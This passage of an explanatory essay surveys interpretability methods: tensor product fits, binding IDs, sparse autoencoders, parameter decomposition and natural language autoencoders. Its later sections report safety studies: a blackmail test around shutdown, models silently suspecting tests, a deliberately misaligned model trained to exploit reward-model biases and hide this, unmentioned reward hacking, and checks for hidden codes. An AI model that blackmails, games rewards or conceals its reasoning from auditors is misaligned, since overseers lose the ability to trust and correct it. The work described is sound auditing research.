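The equation has the same form for every task and layer, but McCoy and colleagues fitted a new set of numbers for each combination of the two. Six tasks and 25 layers make 150 sets, not counting repeat runs. The word "poet" can have a different vector in each set, and the fits don't show whether a common rule connects these vectors. The number of roles also varied, from 185 for arithmetic to 3,771 for code.

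The best kind of role also varied from case to case. For full stops after complex sentences, positions in the word order worked better than grammatical positions, even when the separate network had to produce the sentence's grammatical structure instead of its words. Grammatical roles worked better for the grammar tasks in gpt-oss-20b. A person decoding the model would have to find out which kind of role applied in each case.

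The formula covers only part of what the model does with a question. It adds up one contribution per token, so it has no term for anything that depends on the values of two tokens together, such as the product of −6 and 3. The model must be able to compute such values after the stretch of text that the formula replaces. The formula also doesn't contain the rules for multiplying or for forming passive sentences, which are in the weights that the experiment left unchanged. McCoy and colleagues have described how the model stores a question, which is much less than its whole world model.

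### Editing one part of a structure

If a code is a sum of parts, we should be able to change one part without changing the others. In the letter example, the network stores CA as (7, 4). We can turn the A into a B by subtracting the code for A in second place, (1, 1), and adding the code for B in second place, (2, 2). The result is (8, 5), and applying the two sums above to it gives C and B.

McCoy and colleagues edited the activations of gpt-oss-20b in this way. They tried 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the model gave the answer that fitted the edited question 90.3 percent of the time on average. One edit changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits like this worked in 97.8 percent of cases.

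Changing a role is a harder test, because only the word's place in the structure changes. For example, moving "polite" from the object to the subject in "The economists stopped the polite tourists" should make the model behave as if the economists were polite. Moving adjectives worked 98.0 percent of the time, and moving whole prepositional phrases worked 89.2 percent of the time.

These edits might only change a word's position in the sentence. To check, McCoy and colleagues found pairs of sentences in which an adjective moves from the fifth word to the eighth, but the grammatical change is different. If only word order mattered, either edit would have worked on either sentence. The edit that matched the grammatical change worked in 94 to 100 percent of cases, and the other edit usually worked in fewer than 10 percent. But with relative clauses ("who the professor stops"), the other edit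 worked up to 61 percent of the time, so word order still seems to play some part.

The edits also showed where the model stores this information. Editing a word's own vector was nearly enough to change which word filled a position, but moving a word to another position succeeded substantially less often unless the vectors of later tokens were also edited. A decoder that read each token separately could therefore identify most of the words but miss much of the structure.

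### Words in positions the formula has never seen

A good fit doesn't prove that the network has separate codes for fillers and roles. W can be large enough to hold an independent entry for every combination, in which case the formula is equivalent to a list of 1,500 pairs. McCoy and colleagues built a network with an unrelated random code for each pair, and the formula still fitted it well.

They therefore withheld some combinations from the fitting. For example, they might fit the formula to lists with C in every position but the third, then test whether it produces the right code for a list with C in third place. It can do this only if the network encodes C in third place by the same rule as other letters there. On the network with random codes, the formula failed this test completely.

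A fair comparison has to allow for lucky guesses. If a list has three letters in unfamiliar positions, and a decoder can identify those letters but not their order, there are six possible orders, so guessing will be right one time in six. With n such letters, the chance is 1 in n × (n − 1) × … × 1.

Most networks easily beat this chance level. The exception among the small networks was a standard Transformer that alternated letters from the two ends of the list. At full stops, all seven language models beat chance in the middle layer, but some did no better than chance in the first layer. gpt-oss-20b beat chance on every task except arithmetic.

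These results depend on a change to the fitting procedure. McCoy and colleagues added a penalty on longer filler and role vectors, which makes it harder for the formula to be a disguised list. They compared settings for full stops in three language models. With five combinations withheld, accuracy was 0.00 without the penalty and between 0.86 and 0.90 with it. The table gives the same comparison for gpt-oss-20b with two combinations withheld. Guessing would be right half the time.

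| Task | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Syllogisms | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Running code | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Making sentences passive | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Changing the tense | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Forming questions | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The penalty can't create a system that isn't in the network, so the test is still fair. But because of the penalty, a formula can reproduce a network's behaviour almost perfectly and still have the wrong internal structure. The good results for grammar are strong evidence that the model combines words and positions by a rule. Arithmetic is the exception, and swaps in the J-space also failed for numbers. Language models may handle numbers in a format that neither method captures.

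### Learning the roles automatically

The experimenter supplies the fillers and roles. This is the most serious limitation for whole-model decoding, because nobody can write out the roles for everything a language model represents. McCoy and colleagues deliberately chose tasks where they could make a good guess at *what* a network represents, because they wanted to know *how* it represents that information.

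An earlier method, ROLE, learns the roles by itself. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a small network that translates commands such as "jump left after walk twice" into sequences of actions. In ROLE, a second network reads the command and assigns each word one of 50 roles, or a mixture of them. The roles have no preset meaning, and training adjusts them to make the formula fit.

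With the learned roles, the approximation accuracy was 94.83 percent, compared with 44.00 percent for the best scheme the researchers had devised by hand. The researchers then studied what the roles meant. ROLE assigned role 30 only to the word "and", and used role 17 only in commands containing "after". Role 8 marked the last word of the part before "after", which is where a word like "twice" would be. The researchers wrote rules for assigning the roles, and these matched ROLE's choices exactly for 98.7 percent of new commands.

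So researchers can discover an unfamiliar role scheme and then understand it, at least in a small network with a rigid task. But when Soulos and colleagues tried ROLE on four models that turn English sentences into vectors, they found no good evidence of structure. In three of the four, a formula that ignored word order fitted about as well. The 2026 results suggest that this was partly because of the models tested, since the newer language models clearly encode word order. Those results come from hand-made roles and templated sentences, though, so they don't show that ROLE would work on a large language model given ordinary text.

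McCoy and colleagues point out two other limits of a successful fit. It shows that the roles are sufficient, but not that they are the simplest ones the network could be using. A network that counts only from the left would also fit bidirectional roles, because they include the position from the left. The fit also doesn't explain how the network computes its code. Most networks have no component that calculates tensor products, and several other published binding schemes are special cases of the same formula, so a good fit doesn't show which one the network uses.

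### Tags that link separate tokens

A language model has a vector for each token, so it can also record which things belong together by adding matching tags to their vectors. For example, given the text "Ann lives in Peru. Bob lives in Chad.", the model could add one tag to the vectors for "Ann" and "Peru" and a different tag to those for "Bob" and "Chad". To find out where Bob lives, it would look for the country whose tag matches Bob's. Addition failed for "cats chase dogs", but it works here because the model keeps the sums in separate vectors.

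Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence of such tags, which they call *binding IDs*. Each consists of two vectors, one for the entity and one for its attribute. Binding failed when they substituted random vectors, but it often worked with points between two valid tags or further along the line through them.

The model could reliably tell distant tags apart but had trouble with nearby ones, which suggests that the tags occupy a continuous region of the activation space. This kind of code is useful for decoding because a researcher who had found the region could check whether any two tokens belong together, even without knowing what either means.

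A 2024 paper introduced *propositional probes*, which build on this idea. They use ordinary probes to identify what individual tokens stand for, then use the binding information to join the results into statements, such as "Ann lives in Peru". This is much more informative than a list of "Ann", "Bob", "Peru" and "Chad", which doesn't show who lives where. But someone still has to choose in advance which kinds of property the probes look for.

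Later work found that tags of this sort are only part of the story. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine language models with 2 to 72 billion weights on ten binding tasks. Suppose that a text lists who loves which food, and someone asks who loves jam. The models combine three ways of finding the answer:

- A positional mechanism uses the order of the pairs. If jam is in the fifth pair, it looks for the person in the fifth pair.
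- A lexical mechanism looks for the person whose vector carries information about jam.
- A reflexive mechanism follows a pointer that leads directly to the person's name.

The positional mechanism worked well for pairs near the beginning or end of the text but was imprecise for those in the middle. The other two mechanisms compensated with sharper signals.

A decoder that learned only the positional code would do well on short lists but make mistakes in the middle of long ones. Editing only that code could also leave the model with contradictory information, much as changing "Spanish" to "French" in the J-space didn't stop Claude from writing Spanish.

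Even so, a mixture of mechanisms doesn't rule out decoding. Using one format requires the rules to be few and reusable, and three mechanisms that recur across nine models and ten tasks come much closer to that than a new mechanism for each fact would. The decoder would also need the weight the model gives each mechanism. Finding these weights seems feasible for simple tasks, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a model of their own, and its predictions agreed 95 percent with those of the language models.

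## The case for working through the parts

If a network has no common format, whole-model decoding fails, but feature-by-feature interpretation is still possible. A researcher who has found the feature for French text can use it regardless of how the network stores geography. Fitting a network's code to an equation, as DISCOVER does, also requires guessing the roles in advance. Sparse autoencoders, the main tool for finding features, require no guesses or labels, only a large supply of activations.

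An incomplete set of features is already useful. According to *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), researchers can watch for a feature while the model runs, change its strength to change the model's behaviour, or check whether the model relied on it for a particular answer. Somebody who wants to know when a model represents a security flaw in a piece of code needs only one reliable feature.

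### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

Bricken and colleagues worked with a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so labelling neurons would not have got them far. They trained an autoencoder to rewrite the 512 activations using directions from a dictionary:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation vector x. Each d is a direction of length 1, each f is the strength of that feature on the current input, and b is a fixed starting point. The autoencoder calculates each f as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and replaces negative results with zero. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following as small as possible, on average, over 8 billion activation vectors:

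|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rewritten ones. Without it, the autoencoder could set every strength to zero. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. λ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy.

The penalty is needed because the dictionary has more directions than there are activations (up to 131,072 directions for 512 activations), so the same vector can be written in many ways. For example, a network with two activations might have a dictionary containing (1, 0), (0, 1) and the direction for French from the earlier example, (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3, 4) equals both 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with a total strength of 7, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with a total strength of 5. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second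 has the lower penalty, so training pushes the autoencoder to use only the French direction. The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate the strength slightly, giving 4.95 instead of 5 when λ = 0.1. Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the strongest few features on each input.

A language model can then label each feature by reading texts that activate it, so the whole process takes little human work. In 2024 Anthropic used this process on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in computer code and sycophantic praise. Some features responded to the same thing in several languages and in pictures.

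### Gaps in the dictionary

The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features and covered only the residual stream in the middle of the model. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) points out that Anthropic believed this was orders of magnitude short of a complete set, though nobody has said exactly what a complete set would be. This matters most to anyone who needs to know that something is absent, because a dictionary with gaps can show that a model represents a plan to deceive someone but can't rule one out.

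Another way to measure the gap is to replace a layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and see how much worse the model gets. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a test of this kind on GPT-4, which used a 16-million-feature dictionary for one layer. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as it had after 10 percent of its training. Most of the improvement in training comes early, so the drop in performance is smaller than it sounds. Still, replacing just one layer's activations lost something that the model had spent most of its training learning.

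The features in the dictionary can also be unreliable. Ronge and colleagues repeated Anthropic's main experiments on Llama 3.1, using publicly available autoencoders. They could find features and steer the model with them, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context. They also had trouble distinguishing features on similar themes.

### Curves that a dictionary breaks up

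Larger dictionaries and better training might fix these problems. A more basic objection is that some concepts aren't directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked at Llama 3.1's activations for concepts that vary continuously. The days of the week form a loop, and colours lie on a curved surface arranged by hue and lightness. When the researchers moved the activations gradually from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's predictions also changed gradually, so the model uses these shapes.

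A curve in a language model can be hard to recognise from its features. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a curve from the company's own research that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore". It runs from perfect rhymes such as "door", through near rhymes such as "car", to poor ones such as "wire". A sparse autoencoder rebuilds this curve from 23 features, whose labels include "Words beginning with 'Hor'", statistical correlation, the prefix "morph", human evolutionary history, and the sides of triangles.

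Seventeen of the 23 labels concern words or fragments containing "or", so someone who saw the list might guess that it had to do with sound, but they wouldn't learn that the words are in order from good rhymes to bad. In practice nobody would see the list, because the 23 features are scattered through a dictionary of more than 30,000.

The sparsity penalty helps explain why this happens. Suppose a concept lies on a circle of radius 1. Two directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are enough to describe the top right quarter. The point halfway along that quarter is (0.71, 0.71), so its strengths in those two directions add up to 1.41. If the dictionary has an extra direction pointing at that point, the total is only 1. Every additional direction lowers the penalty for some stretch of the circle, so an autoencoder with spare capacity will cut the circle into short pieces.

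Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 and found that none represented a curve with its own small group of directions. The autoencoders spread each curve over many partly redundant features. On the curve for years, for instance, some features responded to the last digit and activated every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

Interventions can also go wrong when they treat a curve as a straight line. Goodfire trained a small network on "mountain car", a standard exercise in which a car in a valley has to get up a hill. The network learned to predict the next image from the car's current state and a random push to the left or right. Its activations for the car's position formed a curve, with nearby positions next to each other. When the researchers moved the activations along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly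 over the hills. When they moved them in a straight line between two positions, the image became garbled, because the line passed through activations that the network never normally produces. Some lines crossed another part of the curve, and there the car jumped to the wrong place.

Steering along a straight line failed even for position, which is a single number and about as simple as a concept can be. But the network is tiny, and Goodfire acknowledges that such steering is surprisingly powerful in practice.

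### Putting the curves back together

One reply to this objection is to keep the dictionary and work out afterwards which features belong together. The directions themselves don't help much, since two features on the same curve can point in quite different ways. Bhalla and colleagues looked at which features are active at the same time, using a formula from physics called the Ising model:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

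Here sᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't, and p(s) is the probability of a whole pattern of active and inactive features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly features i and j tend to be active together after accounting for everything else. A strongly negative J is as informative as a strongly positive one. For example, features for Monday and Tuesday are rarely active on the same word, which suggests that they cover different parts of the same loop.

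Grouping features with large positive or negative values of J recovered the curves for temperature, colour and political bias. It also revealed a curve that nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues still call the method a workaround, because many features respond to several things and make the groups less distinct.

The other reply is to change the dictionary. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaces each direction with a block of a few directions that switch on and off together. The sparsity rule limits the number of active blocks but not how the activations vary inside a block, so a circle fits into one block of two directions. The length of the block's part of the activation vector shows how strongly the concept is present, and its position shows which version of the concept it is.

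They first tested this on artificial data made by adding known shapes together. Their block-sparse featurizers recovered 93 to 97 percent of each shape's variance, compared with about 53 percent for a standard sparse autoencoder. They then tested InceptionV1, an image classifier in which earlier researchers had found a family of neurons that each detect curved lines at one angle. A sparse autoencoder had found features for some of the angles those neurons missed, while a single block covered all the angles in one connected shape.

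In DINOv3, a more recent vision model, blocks used between two and four dimensions on average, even when they had 16 available. So if vision models are typical, most concepts take up a few dimensions rather than a single direction.

Vision models may not be typical, since pictures show a three-dimensional world. Fel, Kowal and Byun say in their summary, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, that block sparsity is unlikely to suit every domain. Jerpelea (2026) extends the method in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* by allowing blocks of different sizes. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applies blocks to models that control robots, where a standard autoencoder had spread one helix over many features.

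These methods make the parts larger and more natural, but they are still parts. A block for the angle of a curve explains every angle, including angles that no one has tested. That makes it a small encoding scheme of its own, but we can't learn anything from it about the block for colour.

### Taking the weights apart

Any dictionary of activations, with or without blocks, leaves out the knowledge stored in the weights. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* of its work on weights criticises sparse autoencoders for decoding the inputs and outputs of the model's computations but not the model itself.

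Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead. Apollo Research introduced the approach on toy networks, and in 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues scaled it up to a whole, if small, language model. Their method first writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces, using the same kind of multiplication table as the tensor product representation:

W = u₁ ⊗ v₁ + u₂ ⊗ v₂ + … + Δ

Each piece reads from one direction, v, and writes to one direction, u. For example, a piece with v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 2) turns the activations (3, 5) into 3 × (0, 2) = (0, 6), and outputs zero when the first activation is zero. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. Δ is the part of the matrix that the pieces don't account for, and training keeps it small.

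A matrix can be split up like this in endless ways, so the method needs a way to find a meaningful one. A second network takes the model's activations as input and gives each piece an importance between 0 and 1 for each token. If a piece has an importance of 0, it should be possible to remove it, keep it or turn it down partway without changing the model's predictions. If the importance is 1, the piece has to stay as it is.

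The method then tests these claims by varying the strength of the supposedly unimportant pieces, sometimes at random and sometimes in the most damaging combination it can find. Training adjusts the pieces and the importance scores so that these changes affect the predictions as little as possible. It also penalises high importance scores, so that few pieces count as important on any one token. A further penalty on pieces that are important too often helps to separate unrelated functions that have ended up in one piece.

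Testing combinations matters because two pieces can cancel each other out. If one piece adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, which makes them look unimportant, but removing either one alone changes the answer. A test that only removed all the seemingly unimportant pieces together would miss this.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the 24 attention and MLP matrices of their four-layer, 67-million-weight model. They left out the tables that convert tokens to and from activations, and these tables hold more than half of the weights. The method could use up to 38,912 pieces and used about 10,000. On average, 205 of these mattered for any one token.

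Many pieces had a recognisable function. One pair directs attention to recent tokens across several attention heads at once, which would be hard to see by studying each head separately. In "the princess lost her crown", the researchers traced two paths to the word "her". One carries the information that the princess is female, and the other responds to "lost" and makes pronouns like "her" more likely.

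They also changed the model by hand. They found a piece that responds to the eyes of emoticons such as ":)" and made it write in the direction of the letter "o", so that the model predicted surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples also worked and had fewer side effects, and the researchers say they picked an easy case. Still, they could make the edit because they knew what the piece did.

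The decomposition is far from exact. With only the important pieces switched on, the model did as well as it had after roughly 8 to 12 percent of its training. The pieces labeled unimportant sometimes mattered too. A short search found combinations of them that did moderate damage, and a longer search found combinations that wrecked the model's predictions. Individual explanations had the same problem. A set of 14 pieces was enough to predict a closing bracket when everything else was off, but it failed completely when the method switched other pieces back on in the most harmful combination.

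Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that tracing which pieces influence which others doesn't explain the calculation. A wiring diagram shows that two inputs reach the same neuron, but not whether the neuron adds them or responds only when both are present.

It's unclear how well the method will scale. It depends on each input using only a small share of the weights, and a commenter on Bushnaq and colleagues' post announcing the method doubted that transformers are that sparse.

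### When a list has missed the rule

Suppose all of this worked perfectly and produced a complete list of a large model's parts. The list might or might not be the model's encoding scheme, depending on how the list grows.

The weather archive from earlier has 100 stations and 100 possible temperatures, so there are 10,000 possible records. Someone could correctly list the meaning of all 10,000, and anyone could use the list to read the archive. But if the service opened another station, the list would need 100 new entries, while someone who knew the layout would need only the new station's name. When a list needs new entries for every new combination of familiar things, whoever made it has missed the rule that generates the combinations.

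Researchers make this precise by counting the information needed for a full description:

total length = length of the dictionary + length of each input's description in terms of it

A dictionary with one entry for every input makes the second part very short, since each input's description is just an entry number. But the dictionary then grows as fast as the data and has no entry for a new input. A dictionary that captures the rule is much shorter and makes the descriptions only slightly longer.

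The standard sparse autoencoder is trained on something closer to the second part alone, because its penalty covers the features active on each input but not the size of the dictionary. If "red" is (1, 0) and "cube" is (0, 1), then a red cube is (1, 1). Describing it with two features takes a total strength of 2, while a single feature for red cubes takes 1.41, the length of (1, 1). With ten colours and ten shapes, the best dictionary by this measure has 100 entries for the combinations, although 20 would be enough. Researchers see something like this in practice and call it *feature splitting*. As a dictionary gets bigger, broad features are replaced by narrower ones.

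Blocks shorten the description a little. If eight directions are grouped into four blocks of two, specifying the one active block takes 2 bits. An ordinary dictionary that can activate any two of the eight directions has 28 possible pairs, so specifying the active pair takes nearly 5 bits. Describing the position inside the block takes extra bits, but Fel and colleagues found that blocks gave shorter descriptions of DINOv3's activations overall, with the shortest at two to four directions per block.

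Bushnaq and colleagues have stronger evidence that a list of parts can stop growing. They ran their decomposition with room for half to four times the usual number of parts, and each time it used between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly stricter count than the one that gave 10,000. Transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and imitate a layer's calculation, used nearly all the entries they were given.

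The tests on combinations explain the difference. If a decomposition split one piece into 100 near copies, each for its own context, and called only one important at a time, their outputs would add up and ruin the prediction when the method switched the other 99 back on. Bushnaq and colleagues caution that a short description of the weights isn't necessarily a short description of what the weights compute, and that their penalties are only stand-ins for simplicity.

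Even a list that has stopped growing isn't yet an encoding scheme, because no rule derives the label of each of the 10,000 pieces from the numbers in it. Someone who had understood 9,000 of them would still have to study the last thousand one at a time. Whole-model decoding is meant to make that unnecessary, but it can do so only where there is a pattern to find. Nothing about France implies that its capital is called Paris, for example. For facts like this, a long list may be the shortest possible description, and the people compiling it haven't missed a pattern.

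If the parts follow a pattern, listing them can help people find it, as it did with the 192 directions for Othello-GPT's board. A list for a large language model would be much longer. Bushnaq and colleagues found about one piece for every 2,800 weights they decomposed in their model. If that ratio held for gpt-oss-120b, which nobody has tested, its list would have around 40 million entries.

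## The case for training a model to translate

Few people would want to read a list of 40 million parts. Most just want to know what the network represents, and a second model might be able to tell them without anyone working out the code. Similarly, the stranger with the weather archive could hire a former clerk and ask about any record. The clerk looks at record 1752 and says "12 degrees at the airport", but can't explain how the numbering works. But because the stranger doesn't know the format, they can't easily tell when the clerk is making things up.

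### Translating hidden layers into boards

An early attempt used a decoder to translate a network's activations into board positions. The researchers wanted to know whether networks plan by considering possible future states. They guessed that a network would represent these states in the same format as its input. If so, a decoder that had learned the input's format could also read the plans.

The researchers first tried this on Conway's Game of Life. They trained a network to predict, from a starting pattern, how many cells would be alive a few steps later, so it probably had to compute the patterns in between. They then trained a decoder to recover the starting pattern from the network's initial representation, with an extra objective that favoured realistic patterns, and applied it to later representations. The decoded patterns resembled the real later patterns, with average correlations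 between 0.73 and 0.93 depending on the number of steps. But they had also trained the network to count the living cells in the starting pattern, which encouraged it to keep one format throughout, and most networks aren't trained in a way that encourages this.

They then tried an existing AlphaZero chess network. The decoded boards often looked like the current position with pieces added or removed at random. Some layers gave legal queen moves, but not consistently. This could mean that the network doesn't search ahead, or that it does and the decoder missed it.

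The researchers thought networks probably plan with more abstract representations than they use for their input. A person planning a day thinks "drive to work" without picturing the road. A chess network might likewise represent "attack the kingside", and a decoder that can only produce board positions could not express that.

### A round trip through English

A *natural language autoencoder* translates activations into sentences, which can express a plan as easily as a position. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built these for several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Each consists of two language models. The *verbalizer* writes a description of one activation vector, and the *reconstructor* tries to reproduce the vector from the description alone.

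Nobody knows what the correct description of an activation would be, so there are no right answers to train on. The round trip takes their place. If the reconstructor can recover the vector from the text, the text must contain much of the information in the vector. Training therefore makes the following as small as possible:

L = average of |h − R(V(h))|²

Here h is the activation vector, scaled to length 1, V(h) is the verbalizer's description, and R(V(h)) is the reconstruction. The researchers report success as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

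FVE = 1 − L / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

For example, if guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor reduces it to 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1.

Both models begin as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the verbalizer reads. The researchers insert the activation into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a token. An untrained copy has never received such an input and writes nonsense, so the researchers first trained both models on supervised examples. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model would need to keep track of there to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from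 the descriptions. This initial training typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

Reinforcement learning then makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to reconstruct the original vectors more accurately from the latest descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its earlier style of writing. The finished autoencoders reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

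The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though the FVE was rising. Checking whether the descriptions mean what they appear to mean therefore requires a separate test.

### Editing a description to change the model's behaviour

One test is whether changing the description changes what the model does. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completes the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The verbalizer's description at the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit, before the model has written any of the second.

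Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted the original result from the edited one to get a direction, Δ. They then added Δ to the real activation at the line break:

h → h + α|h| × Δ/|Δ|

The number α sets the strength of the change. When it was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the model usually rhymed with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

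The word "mouse" was in the edited description, so the change might only have made that word more likely. In another experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but included a line of code in its instructions that gave a reward for even ones. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the verbalizer's descriptions did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often. Steering in a random direction had less effect. Since the edit didn't name any number, this is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. But the behaviour is fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

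### Signs that a model suspects a test

Anthropic uses these autoencoders mainly to find things that a model represents but doesn't write down. In one safety test, Claude learns that the engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and the researchers watch whether it resorts to blackmail. Opus 4.6 once declined to do so without mentioning a test in its written reasoning, but the verbalizer's description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

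Nobody can check directly whether a model represents a situation as a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that ought to affect this and checked whether the descriptions changed too. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing test awareness if the description of at least one token referred to a test.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) first compared evaluations with ordinary use. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 percent of responses counted as aware of being tested, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. The share was 16 percent in a test of destructive behaviour while coding and 26 percent on a popular coding benchmark, but less than 1 percent in ordinary conversations. Two of 50 internal Anthropic coding sessions counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

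The researchers also steered the model towards or away from a direction for "this is a test", and the measure changed in the expected direction on all six evaluations they tried. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same each time, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

These results show that the descriptions track something related to suspicion, but they don't show how much of it the descriptions detect. On the blackmail test, the method flagged fewer responses than reading the model's written reasoning did. The 50 tokens often didn't include the short passage where the model mentioned a test, and even the descriptions of tokens right next to that passage didn't mention one. An auditor therefore can't treat a description that doesn't mention a test as evidence that the model suspects nothing.

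### Finding a planted motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training data included documents about a made-up Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models (the models that score a system's answers during training). Further training taught it to exploit many of these biases and hide this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because, according to the study, reward models give such recipes higher scores.

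An AI agent then investigated the model to find the motive behind the odd behaviour. With a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data, it succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, saw the chocolate, and found descriptions that linked it to known biases of reward models. The autoencoder didn't help the agent find more of the odd behaviours themselves. When the agent could search the documents from the first stage of training, it found the fake study almost immediately and didn't need the autoencoder.

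This verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had the fake study in its own weights and could have been recalling the study instead of reading it from the activations. But autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases and not reward models, which suggests that the output depended at least partly on the activations. An auditor who chose the wrong layer would therefore have missed the motive.

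### False claims and hidden codes

Two models that train together could develop a private code, in which paragraph order or the choice of synonyms carries information that a human reader wouldn't notice. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. The FVE fell much more when they shortened the descriptions to two or three sentences or removed contradictions, but those changes also remove ordinary information.

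So there is little sign of a hidden code, but the descriptions contain many false claims, and their rate stayed roughly the same throughout training. The errors tend to be wrong details about the right subject. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. True claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and deleting them hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the effect was too noisy to check individual claims. Anthropic recommends reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by other methods.

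*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 post from the MATS research programme, gives the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's accuracy as 64 percent for claims about themes, 28 percent for claims about named things and 24 percent for details. These claims are all about the input, so anyone can check them. Nobody has a similar figure for claims that the model is planning or suspects something.

The post's own experiments are more worrying. The researchers used Anthropic's published code to train autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One had a normal warm start, and for another they told Claude to make every statement in the warm start false. Given an advertisement for a Latin American textile workshop, for instance, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. The autoencoder with the false warm start still reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the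 normal one, even though 99.3 percent of the claims it made were implausible. The normal one also got less plausible with training. Its share of plausible claims fell from 21 percent after the warm start to 7.6 percent after reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning can remove some kinds of error. When the researchers ended every warm-start description with a call to destroy Carthage, the sentence disappeared within the first 12 percent of reinforcement learning. Because it never varied, it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false statement that varies with the input can still be useful, because the reconstructor can learn what kind of text leads to it. The descriptions usually quoted the last word of the input correctly, and an autoencoder trained to describe only the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67.

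Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Slava Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method, found early signs of this. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that his descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did.

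The descriptions from Anthropic's autoencoders aren't entirely arbitrary. The reconstructor's output changed sensibly when researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty", and it still worked when they translated the descriptions into French. But it could also work in French if the descriptions were consistently false. The results on Qwen may partly reflect a small model and a small training set, since the Opus 4.6 autoencoder made more accurate claims with a lower FVE of 0.61. That comparison still shows that a better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a truer description.

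### Training on questions with known answers

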